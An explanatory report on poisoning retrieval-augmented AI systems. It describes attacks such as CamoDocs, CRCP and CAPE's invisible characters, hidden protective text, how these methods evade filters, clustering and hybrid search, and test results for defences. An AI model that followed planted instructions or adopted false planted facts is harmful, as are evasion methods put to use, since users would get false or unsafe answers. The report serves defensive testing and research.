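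Microsoft's *Optimizing Your Content for Inclusion in AI Search Answers* (2025) explains that assistants break pages into pieces, rank the pieces and assemble answers from them. It recommends answering a question directly in one or two sentences, using specific headings and writing sentences that make sense on their own, but gives no measurements of how much this helps. In February 2026, Microsoft rewrote its guidelines for website owners who want to appear in Bing and Copilot. According to the trade publication Search Engine Journal, the new version advises them to name things clearly and consistently, keep each page to one topic and put the essential information near the top.

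This advice suits how splitters and embedding models treat text, and Confundo's training led to similar writing. Honest publishers now have a commercial reason to write compact, answer-first text, so a builder can't treat that style as a sign of an attack.

By contrast, Google's Danny Sullivan asked website owners in January 2026 not to break their content into bite-sized chunks for language models, according to the trade site PPC Land. In a guide for website owners published that May, Google (2026) says that its systems can find the relevant part of a page with several topics, and that nobody needs to split or rewrite content for AI.

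The two companies may both be right about their own products. Search Engine Journal points out that a tactic with no effect on Google Search could still work on other AI agents. A small company's RAG system with a standard splitter and an ordinary embedding model has the weaknesses that self-contained writing addresses, even if Google Search does not.

### Where optimisation becomes manipulation

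Google's AI search sends out several related queries for each question, a technique Google calls query fan-out. A question about a weedy lawn might also trigger searches for herbicides and ways to prevent weeds. This gives publishers a reason to write a separate page for every likely query. The EchoLeak email and the satellite documents of Chen and colleagues also spread one message over many possible questions.

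Google treats such pages as spam if their main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI answers. Its policies distinguish between several practices that can all make text easier to retrieve:

| Practice | Possible benefit in retrieval | Google's position |
|---|---|---|
| Clear headings and sections | Chunks keep their subject | Encouraged, for the reader's sake |
| Breaking a page into tiny pieces for AI | Less dilution | Unnecessary |
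| A page for every variant of a query | More questions matched | Spam if mainly meant to manipulate |
| Seeking inauthentic mentions on other sites | False appearance of agreement | Less helpful than it seems, and other systems block spam |
| Text that visitors cannot easily see | Extra matches without changing the visible page | Spam if solely meant to manipulate search engines |

On 15 May 2026, Google expanded the definition of spam in its spam policies to include attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in its search engine. PPC Land (2026) notes that the change applied existing rules to AI answers without creating new ones. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results.

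Bing's rules changed in a similar way. Search Engine Journal reports that the section on keyword stuffing now also covers "artificially engineered language", meaning content designed to trigger citations or AI responses. Prompt injection, which the rules used to mention only briefly, now has its own section.

Most of these rules depend on the author's purpose, which is hard to infer from the text. Microsoft tells publishers that assistants can often copy a question and its answer word for word, so a publisher who follows this advice is also, in a sense, writing to trigger citations. The intended difference is presumably whether the page is also useful to a human reader.

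Hidden text and planted instructions are easier to identify, because a search engine can look for them without knowing why the author wrote them. A visible, well-written page that gives a false cleaning interval for a heat pump is harder to identify, because it looks like an honest page. One-sided pages are harder still. A manufacturer can publish twenty accurate articles that favour its own pump, and Wu and Saxena's experiment suggests that such articles could crowd out other views.

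Search engines also can't enforce their rules outside their own results. If the property company copies web pages into its RAG collection, a spam penalty from Google doesn't remove them from the collection.

### Publishers who poison their own pages

Researchers have proposed that publishers use these methods to stop others from reusing their content without permission. Hu and colleagues tested this by creating an academic homepage for a fictitious person and adding Confundo texts to the page's source code. Styling instructions hid the texts, so the page looked the same to visitors. A RAG system built from the unprotected source code correctly answered 40 questions about the person, but only 2 of them when built from the protected version.

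The test favoured the publisher. The invented person presumably had no other pages on the web, so the planted texts had few genuine texts to compete with. The system also read raw source code, including text that a browser would not display. A scraper that keeps only visible text would remove the protection. Hu and colleagues did not test how the hidden text affects legitimate assistants or screen readers, programs that read pages aloud to blind users.

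*Out of Sight* (Wang, July 2026) proposes Compression-Aware Protective Evolution (CAPE), a method that adds invisible characters to a text. People see the same words, but a language model that summarises the text loses much of its content. CAPE targets compression on the assumption that an agent that has got past a website's access controls will still have to condense what it reads.

CAPE first searches for character sequences that make an open model's next-word predictions more uncertain and less like ordinary language. It then combines and mutates the best ones, tries the results on the target model and keeps those that damage its summaries most. It queries the target up to 100 times for each text. By default, the sequence is a twentieth as long as the text it protects.

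The table gives Wang's score for lost information, where higher means more loss:

| Target and type of characters | Long documents | Code | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, random invisible characters | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1, CAPE | 56.4 | 40.6 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, random invisible characters | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, CAPE | 51.9 | 34.1 | 44.1 |

Random invisible characters did almost nothing, so the damage came from the particular sequences. Sequences found on the open model scored 30.7 on long documents with GPT-4.1 without further adaptation, about half the complete method's score. The lower score matters because publishers don't know which model will read their pages. Wang reports that sequences for several targets can be combined into one that works on all four systems tested, but a publisher would still have to choose those systems in advance. Both models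 in the table came out in 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

CAPE also reduced the accuracy of agents built with LangGraph, a framework for agent software, by 59.7%, while random characters reduced it by 2.1%. The paper's introduction also reports the 59.7% figure for GitHub Copilot, but the Copilot experiment measured different outcomes, finding more failures in the generated code and more malformed output.

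A crawler can defend itself by deleting invisible characters before it summarises a page. Wang acknowledges this but says that deleting them by default could damage content in which formatting matters, such as code. A crawler could still clean prose and leave code alone, though this is less convenient. The experiments assumed a crawler that does no cleaning.

### The objection from legitimate readers

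Protective text affects every program that processes it, including those the publisher would welcome. Suppose the heat pump's manufacturer hides false cleaning intervals in its online guide to deter scrapers. A tenant who asks an assistant to read the page could get one of those intervals as the manufacturer's recommendation. CAPE's damage may be easier to notice because some summaries come out repetitive or malformed, but a summary that only omits a safety warning can look normal.

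The effect on screen readers depends on how the publisher hides the text. Hu and colleagues' example setting normally removes text from the accessibility tree, the description of a page that screen readers use. White text on a white background usually stays in the tree, so blind visitors could hear it read aloud. Google's spam policy allows text that is available only to screen readers if it is meant to help their users, but protective false text is not meant to help them. Some browser agents also use the accessibility tree, according to Google's guide, while others inspect the page's underlying structure, where the hidden text remains.

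Wang concedes that protection of this kind could obstruct accessibility services, legitimate auditing and scholarly crawlers. Wang replies that CAPE leaves the visible text unchanged, and that platforms and standards bodies should develop ways to disclose such protection. Unchanged visible text doesn't help a blind person who relies on an AI summary. Disclosure would help legitimate services, but if it is public, unauthorised crawlers could also use it to identify which pages to clean.

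Publishers can instead state their wishes openly with page tags. Search Engine Journal reports that NOARCHIVE keeps a page's content out of Copilot's answers, while NOCACHE limits Copilot to the page's address, title and snippet. These tags work only with companies that honour them. Wang justifies CAPE by arguing that many agents ignore such rules, since they can browse like ordinary visitors.

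## Which defences work, and how can a builder test a pipeline?

A defence can act at any stage between a document's arrival and the model's answer. Some defences stop simple attacks almost completely, but most do much worse against an attacker who has prepared for them. One well-known filter can discard so much legitimate text that retrieval becomes nearly useless.

### Ingestion

The most direct defence is to keep planted text out of the collection. A provenance check records who wrote a passage and how it arrived, so the owner can reject some sources and treat others with caution. Rejecting sources reduces coverage, since a company that admits only its own manuals can't answer from forum posts or incoming email. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe an attack built to get past filters, and concede that it is harder to carry out where the owner controls or reviews what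 enters the collection. They don't measure how much harder, because their experiments, like most in this field, start with the planted documents already in the collection.

A check on whole pages misses untrusted text on a trusted page. For example, a comment below the heat pump guide comes from the manufacturer's own website. The builder can instead record the author of each passage and have the splitter cut wherever the author changes. But the guide no longer dilutes a comment that has its own chunk, so the comment may match a question better than before. The extra cut therefore helps only if the author's name stays attached to the chunk and a later stage uses it.

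Removing hidden text is simpler. The software can render each page as a browser would, keep only the text a visitor would see, and delete invisible characters from prose. This would have removed the texts that Hu and colleagues hid in a homepage. It does not stop visible false claims, and it can delete useful text such as image descriptions for screen readers.

Fluency filters flag text that a language model predicts poorly, usually measured by perplexity, which is low for ordinary prose and high for odd strings of tokens. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) gives perplexities of 20 to 40 for typical web text and 50 to 80 for technical documentation, using the older model GPT-2. The CamoDocs texts average about 400 with the same model, so a fluency filter might catch many of them, although it would also tend to flag legitimate parts lists and code. Confundo's texts would pass because they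 were more predictable than the real text. In a test by Hu and colleagues, they averaged 13, while the legitimate Harry Potter collection scored 23.

### Retrieval

Thornton tested hybrid keyword and embedding search in March 2026 with the formula

score = α × embedding score + (1 − α) × BM25 score

where the software first scales both scores to between 0 and 1 for each question. Suppose a planted chunk has an embedding score of 0.95 but shares few words with the question, so its keyword score is 0.10. An honest chunk has scores of 0.80 and 0.70. With embeddings alone (α = 1), the planted chunk wins. With α = 0.5, it loses by 0.525 to 0.75.

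The attack in this study uses two planted documents. One is mostly harmless and links an ordinary topic to the attacker's topic, while the other carries the harmful instructions. An optimisation program adjusts the wording of both to raise their embedding similarity. The collection held 67,941 question-and-answer posts from Security Stack Exchange, a forum for security professionals. With embeddings alone, both documents reached the top five in 19 of 50 attacks (38%). With hybrid search, this happened in none of the 50, whether α was 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. A result of 0 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

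Thornton then let the attacker optimise for embeddings and keywords together. Both documents appeared in the results in all 25 trials. A trial counted as an overall success only if the documents also stayed out of the results for most unrelated questions. The joint attack succeeded overall in 20% of trials at α = 0.7, 36% at 0.5 and 44% at 0.3.

The paper concludes that hybrid search still makes attacks considerably harder, but it compares these figures with the original 38%, which counts only how often both documents were retrieved. On that measure, the joint attack scored 100%. On the stricter measure, the original attack on embeddings alone succeeded in 6% of cases. The prepared attacker therefore did better against hybrid search than the unprepared one did without it, though part of the difference may come from the joint test's much smaller collection of 2,000 posts. The advice to set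 α at 0.5 or lower is also hard to justify, since 0.7 blocked the simple attack equally well and let through the fewest joint attacks.

Thornton also did not test attacks that search by trial and error without gradients, or measure how the weighting affects the quality of ordinary results. The description of the experiments doesn't cover document splitting. The hybrid results count only cases where both planted documents were retrieved, so they don't show how often the harmful one was retrieved alone. Attacks that use the question's own words should have less trouble with keyword scoring. Hu and colleagues, for example, report near-perfect retrieval rates for Confundo's texts with BM25 and with an open-source hybrid engine.

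The choice of similarity measure also matters. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found systems that rank by dot product especially vulnerable. The dot product depends on the length of the embedding vectors as well as their direction, so an attacker can raise a chunk's score by lengthening its vector or by turning it towards the question's vector. Cosine similarity divides by the lengths, so only direction affects the score. Switching to cosine similarity takes little computation, but it can harm results if the embedding model was trained for the dot product.

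A builder can also monitor which documents the pipeline retrieves for which questions. Thornton calculates the share of each document's retrievals that come from sensitive rather than ordinary questions, and flags documents with a share near 1. At a setting that raised fewer than ten alerts a day, this caught 67% of planted documents in a Wikipedia collection but only 17% in the security forum, where legitimate posts also deal with sensitive subjects.

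### Selection

Many attacks copy the user's question into the planted text to raise its rank, which makes them easy to detect. Jung and colleagues built a simple query detector that discards a retrieved document if part of it closely matches the question's wording and word order. It kept the success rates of three older attacks below 12% in every test. The researchers report little effect on ordinary accuracy, because legitimate documents in their collections rarely repeat a whole question. A company's FAQ page often does, so a builder should check for such pages before using the detector.

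TrustRAG groups the retrieved documents by their embeddings and removes unusually tight clusters, which works when an attacker plants several similar documents for one question. It then removes documents that conflict with what the language model learned in training, which works when that training covered the subject.

CamoDocs, from August 2026, tests such filters with documents that mix honest and false text. For each question, a language model writes honest and false drafts, and the attack cuts them into pieces. It replaces some words in the honest pieces to push their embeddings apart, which makes the finished documents less likely to form a tight cluster. It then joins each honest piece to a false one to make ten planted documents, none of which needs to contain the question.

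The next table gives the ASR on HotpotQA with Llama 3.1-8B. CorruptRAG is an older attack that plants one short document per question, while the other two plant ten.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | CamoDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query detection | 8% | 6% | 75% |
| Divide-and-Vote (answers from groups of passages, then a vote) | 55% | 20% | 59% |
| RobustRAG (answers from single passages, then combined) | 53% | 51% | 53% |
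| Isolation Forest (a general outlier detector) | 62% | 53% | 76% |
| Language model as a filter | 60% | 71% | 71% |
| Reranker | 62% | 81% | 62% |
| TrustRAG | 8% | 30% | 29% |

TrustRAG was the strongest defence against CamoDocs. The false drafts alone had an attack success rate (ASR) of 8.7% against it. Adding honest text and mixing the pieces raised the ASR only to 11.5%, but also spreading the embeddings apart raised it to 28.7%. CorruptRAG reached 30% without any disguise, because a single document cannot form a cluster for TrustRAG to detect. When Jung and colleagues planted ten CorruptRAG documents instead of one, its ASR fell to 8%.

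The headline figures for CamoDocs come from HotpotQA, the dataset where it did best. Its average attack success rate across the seven defences was 61% there, but only 32% on Natural Questions and 25% on MS MARCO. PoisonedRAG did better on those two datasets, averaging 42% and 43%. The CamoDocs averages of 62% for GPT-5.4-mini and 55% for Claude Haiku 4.5 are also for HotpotQA. Splitting documents into chunks might weaken the attack further, since a cut between the two halves of a document would separate the false claim from its disguise, but the main experiments don't test this.

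TrustRAG's cost can be severe. Jung and colleagues ran it without any attack on NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news events that a model can't answer from memory:

| Setup, no attack | Documents removed | Accuracy, NeoQA | Documents removed | Accuracy, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 0% | 29% | 0% | 49% |
| With TrustRAG | 91% | 6% | 13% | 44% |
| No retrieval | 100% | 3% | 100% | 37% |

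On NeoQA, the filter removed almost everything, and changing its clustering threshold never brought accuracy above 13%. Genuine documents about one event may resemble each other as closely as planted ones do. A property company has the same problem if its equipment guides are similar and weren't in the model's training data. The loss on HotpotQA looks mild partly because the model can answer many of the questions without retrieval, so a builder should measure how much a filter lowers accuracy on questions that the model can't answer alone.

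Nie and colleagues tested CRCP, the attack optimised for splitting and reranking, against four defences. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, the ASR was:

| Defence | How it works | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 92% |
| InstructRAG | The model writes out a rationale that relates the documents to the answer | 84% |
| SeCon-RAG | Filters by meaning, then takes conflicts into account when answering | 78% |
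| AstuteRAG | Combines the documents with the model's own knowledge | 73% |
| TrustRAG | Removes tight clusters and conflicting documents | 69% |

No defence brought CRCP's attack success rate below 65% with any of four models on three datasets, even though CRCP's optimisation did not take the defences into account. Nie and colleagues explain that CRCP needs only one good passage, so filters that look for agreement among planted documents have little to detect. However, their paper's ablation figures conflict, which is a reason for caution. The paper also does not report how much each defence reduces accuracy when there is no attack.

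### Assembly

A limit per source, like the 500-token allowance in the heat pump example, stops one publisher from filling the prompt. It also supports defences that rely on a majority. If the prompt holds five passages, each from a different source, an attacker needs to control three sources to outnumber the honest ones, however many documents each source contains. However, a good manual may hold the answer in two chunks, and a strict limit would admit only one. The limit also depends on the provenance check at ingestion, because an attacker may publish under several names.

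Diversity rules, which penalise passages that resemble those already selected, don't require source information. Like TrustRAG's clustering, they rely on similarity between passages, which CamoDocs reduces by spreading its embeddings apart. Both also have trouble with honest text, because two independent guides that give the same cleaning interval look redundant even though their agreement is useful evidence. Neither Jung and colleagues nor Nie and colleagues tested source limits or diversity rules.

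### Generation

When a model reads all the passages together, one passage can change how it interprets the others. RobustRAG prevents this by having the model answer from each passage separately and then combining the answers, which takes several model calls per question instead of one. It assumes that fewer than half of the passages are planted, so with five passages it can tolerate two planted ones.

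CamoDocs planted ten documents per question, which broke this assumption and helps to explain its ASR of 53%. But CorruptRAG planted only one and still succeeded on 51% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 30% on Natural Questions and 20% on MS MARCO. HotpotQA answers often need facts from several documents, and the attack probably did better there because only the planted passage could answer such a question alone.

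*Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, February 2026) proposes a form of isolation that needs less computation. In an ordinary model, each token can draw on every earlier token, including those in other documents. Sparse Document Attention RAG (SDAG) blocks attention between documents. A token in the third document can draw on the instructions and on earlier tokens in the same document, but not on the first two documents. The question and the answer can still draw on all the documents, so the model can combine facts from them.

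The researchers put planted passages directly among retrieved 100-word passages from Wikipedia. They compared SDAG with RAGDefender, which filters out planted documents partly by their similarity. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on Natural Questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Planted passages | No defence | SDAG | RAGDefender | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 17% | 33% | 17% |
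| 2 of 5 | 52% | 39% | 19% | 16% |
| 3 of 10 | 55% | 43% | 20% | 14% |

The two methods complement each other because SDAG works best against a single planted passage, which gives a similarity filter little to compare, while RAGDefender works best against several. But adding SDAG to RAGDefender reduced accuracy by about four points when there were two or three planted passages, and raised it slightly when there was one.

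The reason SDAG works is less clear. Dekel and colleagues argue that planted text can corrupt the model's internal representation of honest passages, and they present a separate experiment in support. In the main single-passage test, however, the planted passage came last. Earlier tokens can't draw on later ones, so it couldn't have corrupted the representation of the honest passages even without SDAG. The benefit in that test must come from isolating the planted passage from the honest ones before it, or the honest ones from each other. SDAG also helped when the planted passage came first or at a random position.

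SDAG requires control over the model's attention, so customers of a commercial model can't add it themselves. It also lowered accuracy when there was no attack. A short round of fine-tuning restored it, but a builder then has to train the model as well as change the software.

In paraphrasing, a language model rewords the question, the retrieved passages or both before they reach the answering model. Hu and colleagues tested this defence against Confundo. With Llama 3-8B, the attack success rate fell from 88% to 81% with reworded questions, 76% with reworded passages and 73% with both. With Qwen3-8B, it never fell below 83%. Paraphrasing breaks up carefully chosen strings of words, but an accurate paraphrase preserves any false claim in the passage. It also adds model calls, and a careless paraphrase could change a part number or a safety limit in a legitimate passage.

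The answering model is the last line of defence. Thornton inserted planted instructions into the context of five models and tested each model in 15 scenarios. The attacks succeeded in 47% of scenarios for GPT-5.3, the lowest rate, and 93% for Llama 4, the highest. They succeeded in 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but a separate language model judged only 7% of its responses to be safety violations, so the ranking depends on how success is scored. These scenarios involve harmful instructions, such as how to bypass a login. Safety training gives a model less reason to reject false information such as the wrong cleaning interval for a heat pump.

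### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Testing a defence against an old attack shows only how it performs against attackers who don't know about it. Most of these defences look for a side effect of the attack, such as a copied question, a tight cluster or a lack of keywords, and lose much of their value if the attacker can succeed without it. Query detection held older attacks below 12%, but CamoDocs reached 75% on HotpotQA by leaving the question out. Hybrid search blocked every pair of documents optimised for embeddings alone, but none of the pairs optimised for both embedding and keyword scores.

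Keeping the defence secret is a poor solution because the methods are public, so an attacker can build a similar pipeline and optimise against it. CRCP does this for rerankers. CamoDocs spreads its embeddings using a different embedding model from the target system's, but its average attack success rate on HotpotQA was still 41% when the target used OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002.

A defence can still help if evading it makes the attack less effective. On MS MARCO with Llama 3.1-8B, adding the question to the CamoDocs documents made them match the query better and raised their average attack success rate from 25% to 47%, but query detection then reduced it to 12%. Without the question, the documents got past the detector, but the attack succeeded only 28% of the time.

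It is therefore useful to judge a defence by the most successful attack against it. For query detection with the same model, the highest ASR among the five attacks tested was 75% on HotpotQA, 40% on Natural Questions and 28% on MS MARCO. For TrustRAG, the corresponding figures were 30%, 17% and 19%, which don't account for the honest text that TrustRAG removes. Even these figures may be too low, since a new attack could do better.

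Dekel and colleagues tested SDAG against two adaptive attackers. One saw the honest passages the system had retrieved, and the other revised the planted text after reading the system's answer. SDAG still did better than ordinary attention against both. A builder can run a similar test by giving a colleague the complete pipeline, defences included, and a fixed number of attempts to get a harmless false fact into an answer.

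### Following a test passage through the pipeline

An overall attack success rate (ASR) doesn't show where an attack failed. A low rate may come from a strong defence or from a chunk boundary that happened to split the planted claim. To tell these apart, the builder can add test passages to a copy of the collection and record what happens to each one at every stage of the pipeline.

Suppose 1,000 runs give these results:

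| Check | Share of remaining runs that pass | Runs left |
|---|---|---|
| The passage survives splitting in one piece | 0.70 | 700 |
| The retriever returns the chunk | 0.80 | 560 |
| The reranker keeps it | 0.60 | 336 |
| Packing puts it in the prompt | 0.90 | 302 |
| It changes the answer | 0.75 | 227 |

Each share counts only the runs that passed the previous check, so the overall rate is their product:

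0.70 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.227, or about 23%

The reranker stops the largest share here. A stricter reranker that kept 30% of the chunks instead of 60% would lower the overall rate to 11%, as long as the later shares stayed the same. Those shares could rise, because passages that get through a stricter reranker may also be better at changing the answer. The builder therefore has to rerun the whole test after changing any stage.

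If an attacker's text always survived splitting, the overall rate would rise from the measured 23% to 32%. If it also always passed the reranker, the rate would reach 54%. Most of the system's apparent safety may therefore come from two stages that attackers already know how to prepare for.

The test passages should contain an invented fact that the model can't know from training, such as a cleaning interval for a fictitious pump. The collection also needs legitimate documents that give a different interval, so that the planted one isn't the only answer available. Running the same questions without the test passages shows how often the model gives the false answer by chance.

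The builder should record broken passages separately, because a fragment can still change an answer, as AuthChain's success with small chunks suggests. A table that drops every broken passage at the first check would miss these cases. The builder should also track the correct answer through the same stages, with and without the planted text. If it reaches the prompt in 90% of runs without the attack and 60% with it, the planted text is displacing it, even when the model doesn't repeat the false claim.

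A test's precision depends on the number of questions. With 100 independent questions, a measured rate of 23% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the test can't distinguish two chunk sizes whose true rates are 20% and 25%. With 1,000 questions, the margin is about 2.6 points.

### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing compares two runs of a system instead of checking one answer against a reference. The tester changes the input in a known way and states in advance whether and how the output should change. For example, moving every chunk boundary should not change the answer to the tenant's question, because the guide's content is the same.

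Kim and colleagues designed 11 such changes for RAG systems, including typing errors, irrelevant sentences, contradictory facts and a different embedding model. They applied them to 300 questions from each of five datasets, four on finance and one on fictional people and places. Some changes altered the documents or index before retrieval, and others altered the retrieved text. Across 28,500 tests, the answer broke the expected rule in 4.9–10.2% of cases on average, depending on the dataset and where the change was made.

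Three of the changes concern chunk boundaries:

| Change to the index | Answers that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Merge neighbouring chunks in pairs | 2.3–8.1% |
| Split each chunk in two | 5.0–14.7% |
| Move the boundaries by half a chunk | 7.3–11.0% |

These figures measure how sensitive ordinary answers are to the cuts, with no attacker involved. They are probably higher than they would be in a typical system, because the default configuration retrieved only one chunk per question.

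The same changes can show whether an attack failed by luck. If a planted passage has no effect with the normal boundaries but changes the answer when they move by half a chunk, the first result is weak evidence that the system is safe. A builder can test each passage on the original, shifted, merged and split indexes and report the highest success rate as well as the average.

A security test needs to reverse one of the rules. Kim and colleagues designed their tests for collections whose facts change legitimately, so when a new statement contradicts an old one, they generally want the system to update its answer or mention the conflict. If the new statement was planted, updating the answer gives the attacker what they want. The test should instead require the system to keep the supported answer or report the disagreement, unless the new statement comes from a source with the authority to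 change that answer.

The method needs two or three model calls per test, some of them to check whether two answers mean the same thing. Kim and colleagues also kept only questions that the model answered correctly with the documents and incorrectly without them. This filter is useful in a security test too, because a model that can answer without the documents may still answer correctly when retrieval fails.

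### Comparing results between studies

RAG Security Bench, by Zhang and colleagues, tests 13 attacks and 7 defences under the same conditions. Some attacks make the system give false answers to chosen questions, and others use texts that make it refuse to answer. The benchmark uses five standard question sets and two enlarged versions of each, which add honest texts containing the correct answer.

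Defences that change the prompt or the retrieval procedure reduced refusals but gave little protection against false answers. Detectors of planted text barely affected most attacks. Methods that combine detection with other changes worked best but still gave only partial protection.

The enlarged collections had a much clearer effect, which fits the earlier finding that extra honest documents help. On Natural Questions, the attack success rate of the basic version of PoisonedRAG fell from 62% to 11% in the medium collection and 3% in the large one. For the more persistent of two CorruptRAG variants, it fell from 88% to 50% and 20%. This defence needs many documents that answer each question correctly, and a company with one heat pump guide doesn't have them.

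The benchmark makes attacks easier to compare, but its main findings don't cover chunk size, overlap or packing. For results on these to be comparable, a study should report:

- **Chunk unit and size.** The number alone is ambiguous, since it may count tokens or characters.
- **Overlap.** It affects how often a planted passage stays whole.
- **Document length.** A short planted document may fit into one chunk, so the splitter never tests it. The study should also state whether the attacker adds a whole document or a passage in someone else's.
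- **The value of *k*.** It determines how many honest chunks can accompany the planted ones, so the number of planted documents per question belongs next to it.
- **The reranker's cut-off.** Without it, readers can't tell whether the reranker could remove planted text.
- **The packing rule.** The token budget and the treatment of chunks that don't fit can decide whether the honest answer reaches the model.

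Neither Hu and colleagues nor Nie and colleagues report all of these settings, so a builder who wants to reproduce their results has to guess the missing values or test several.
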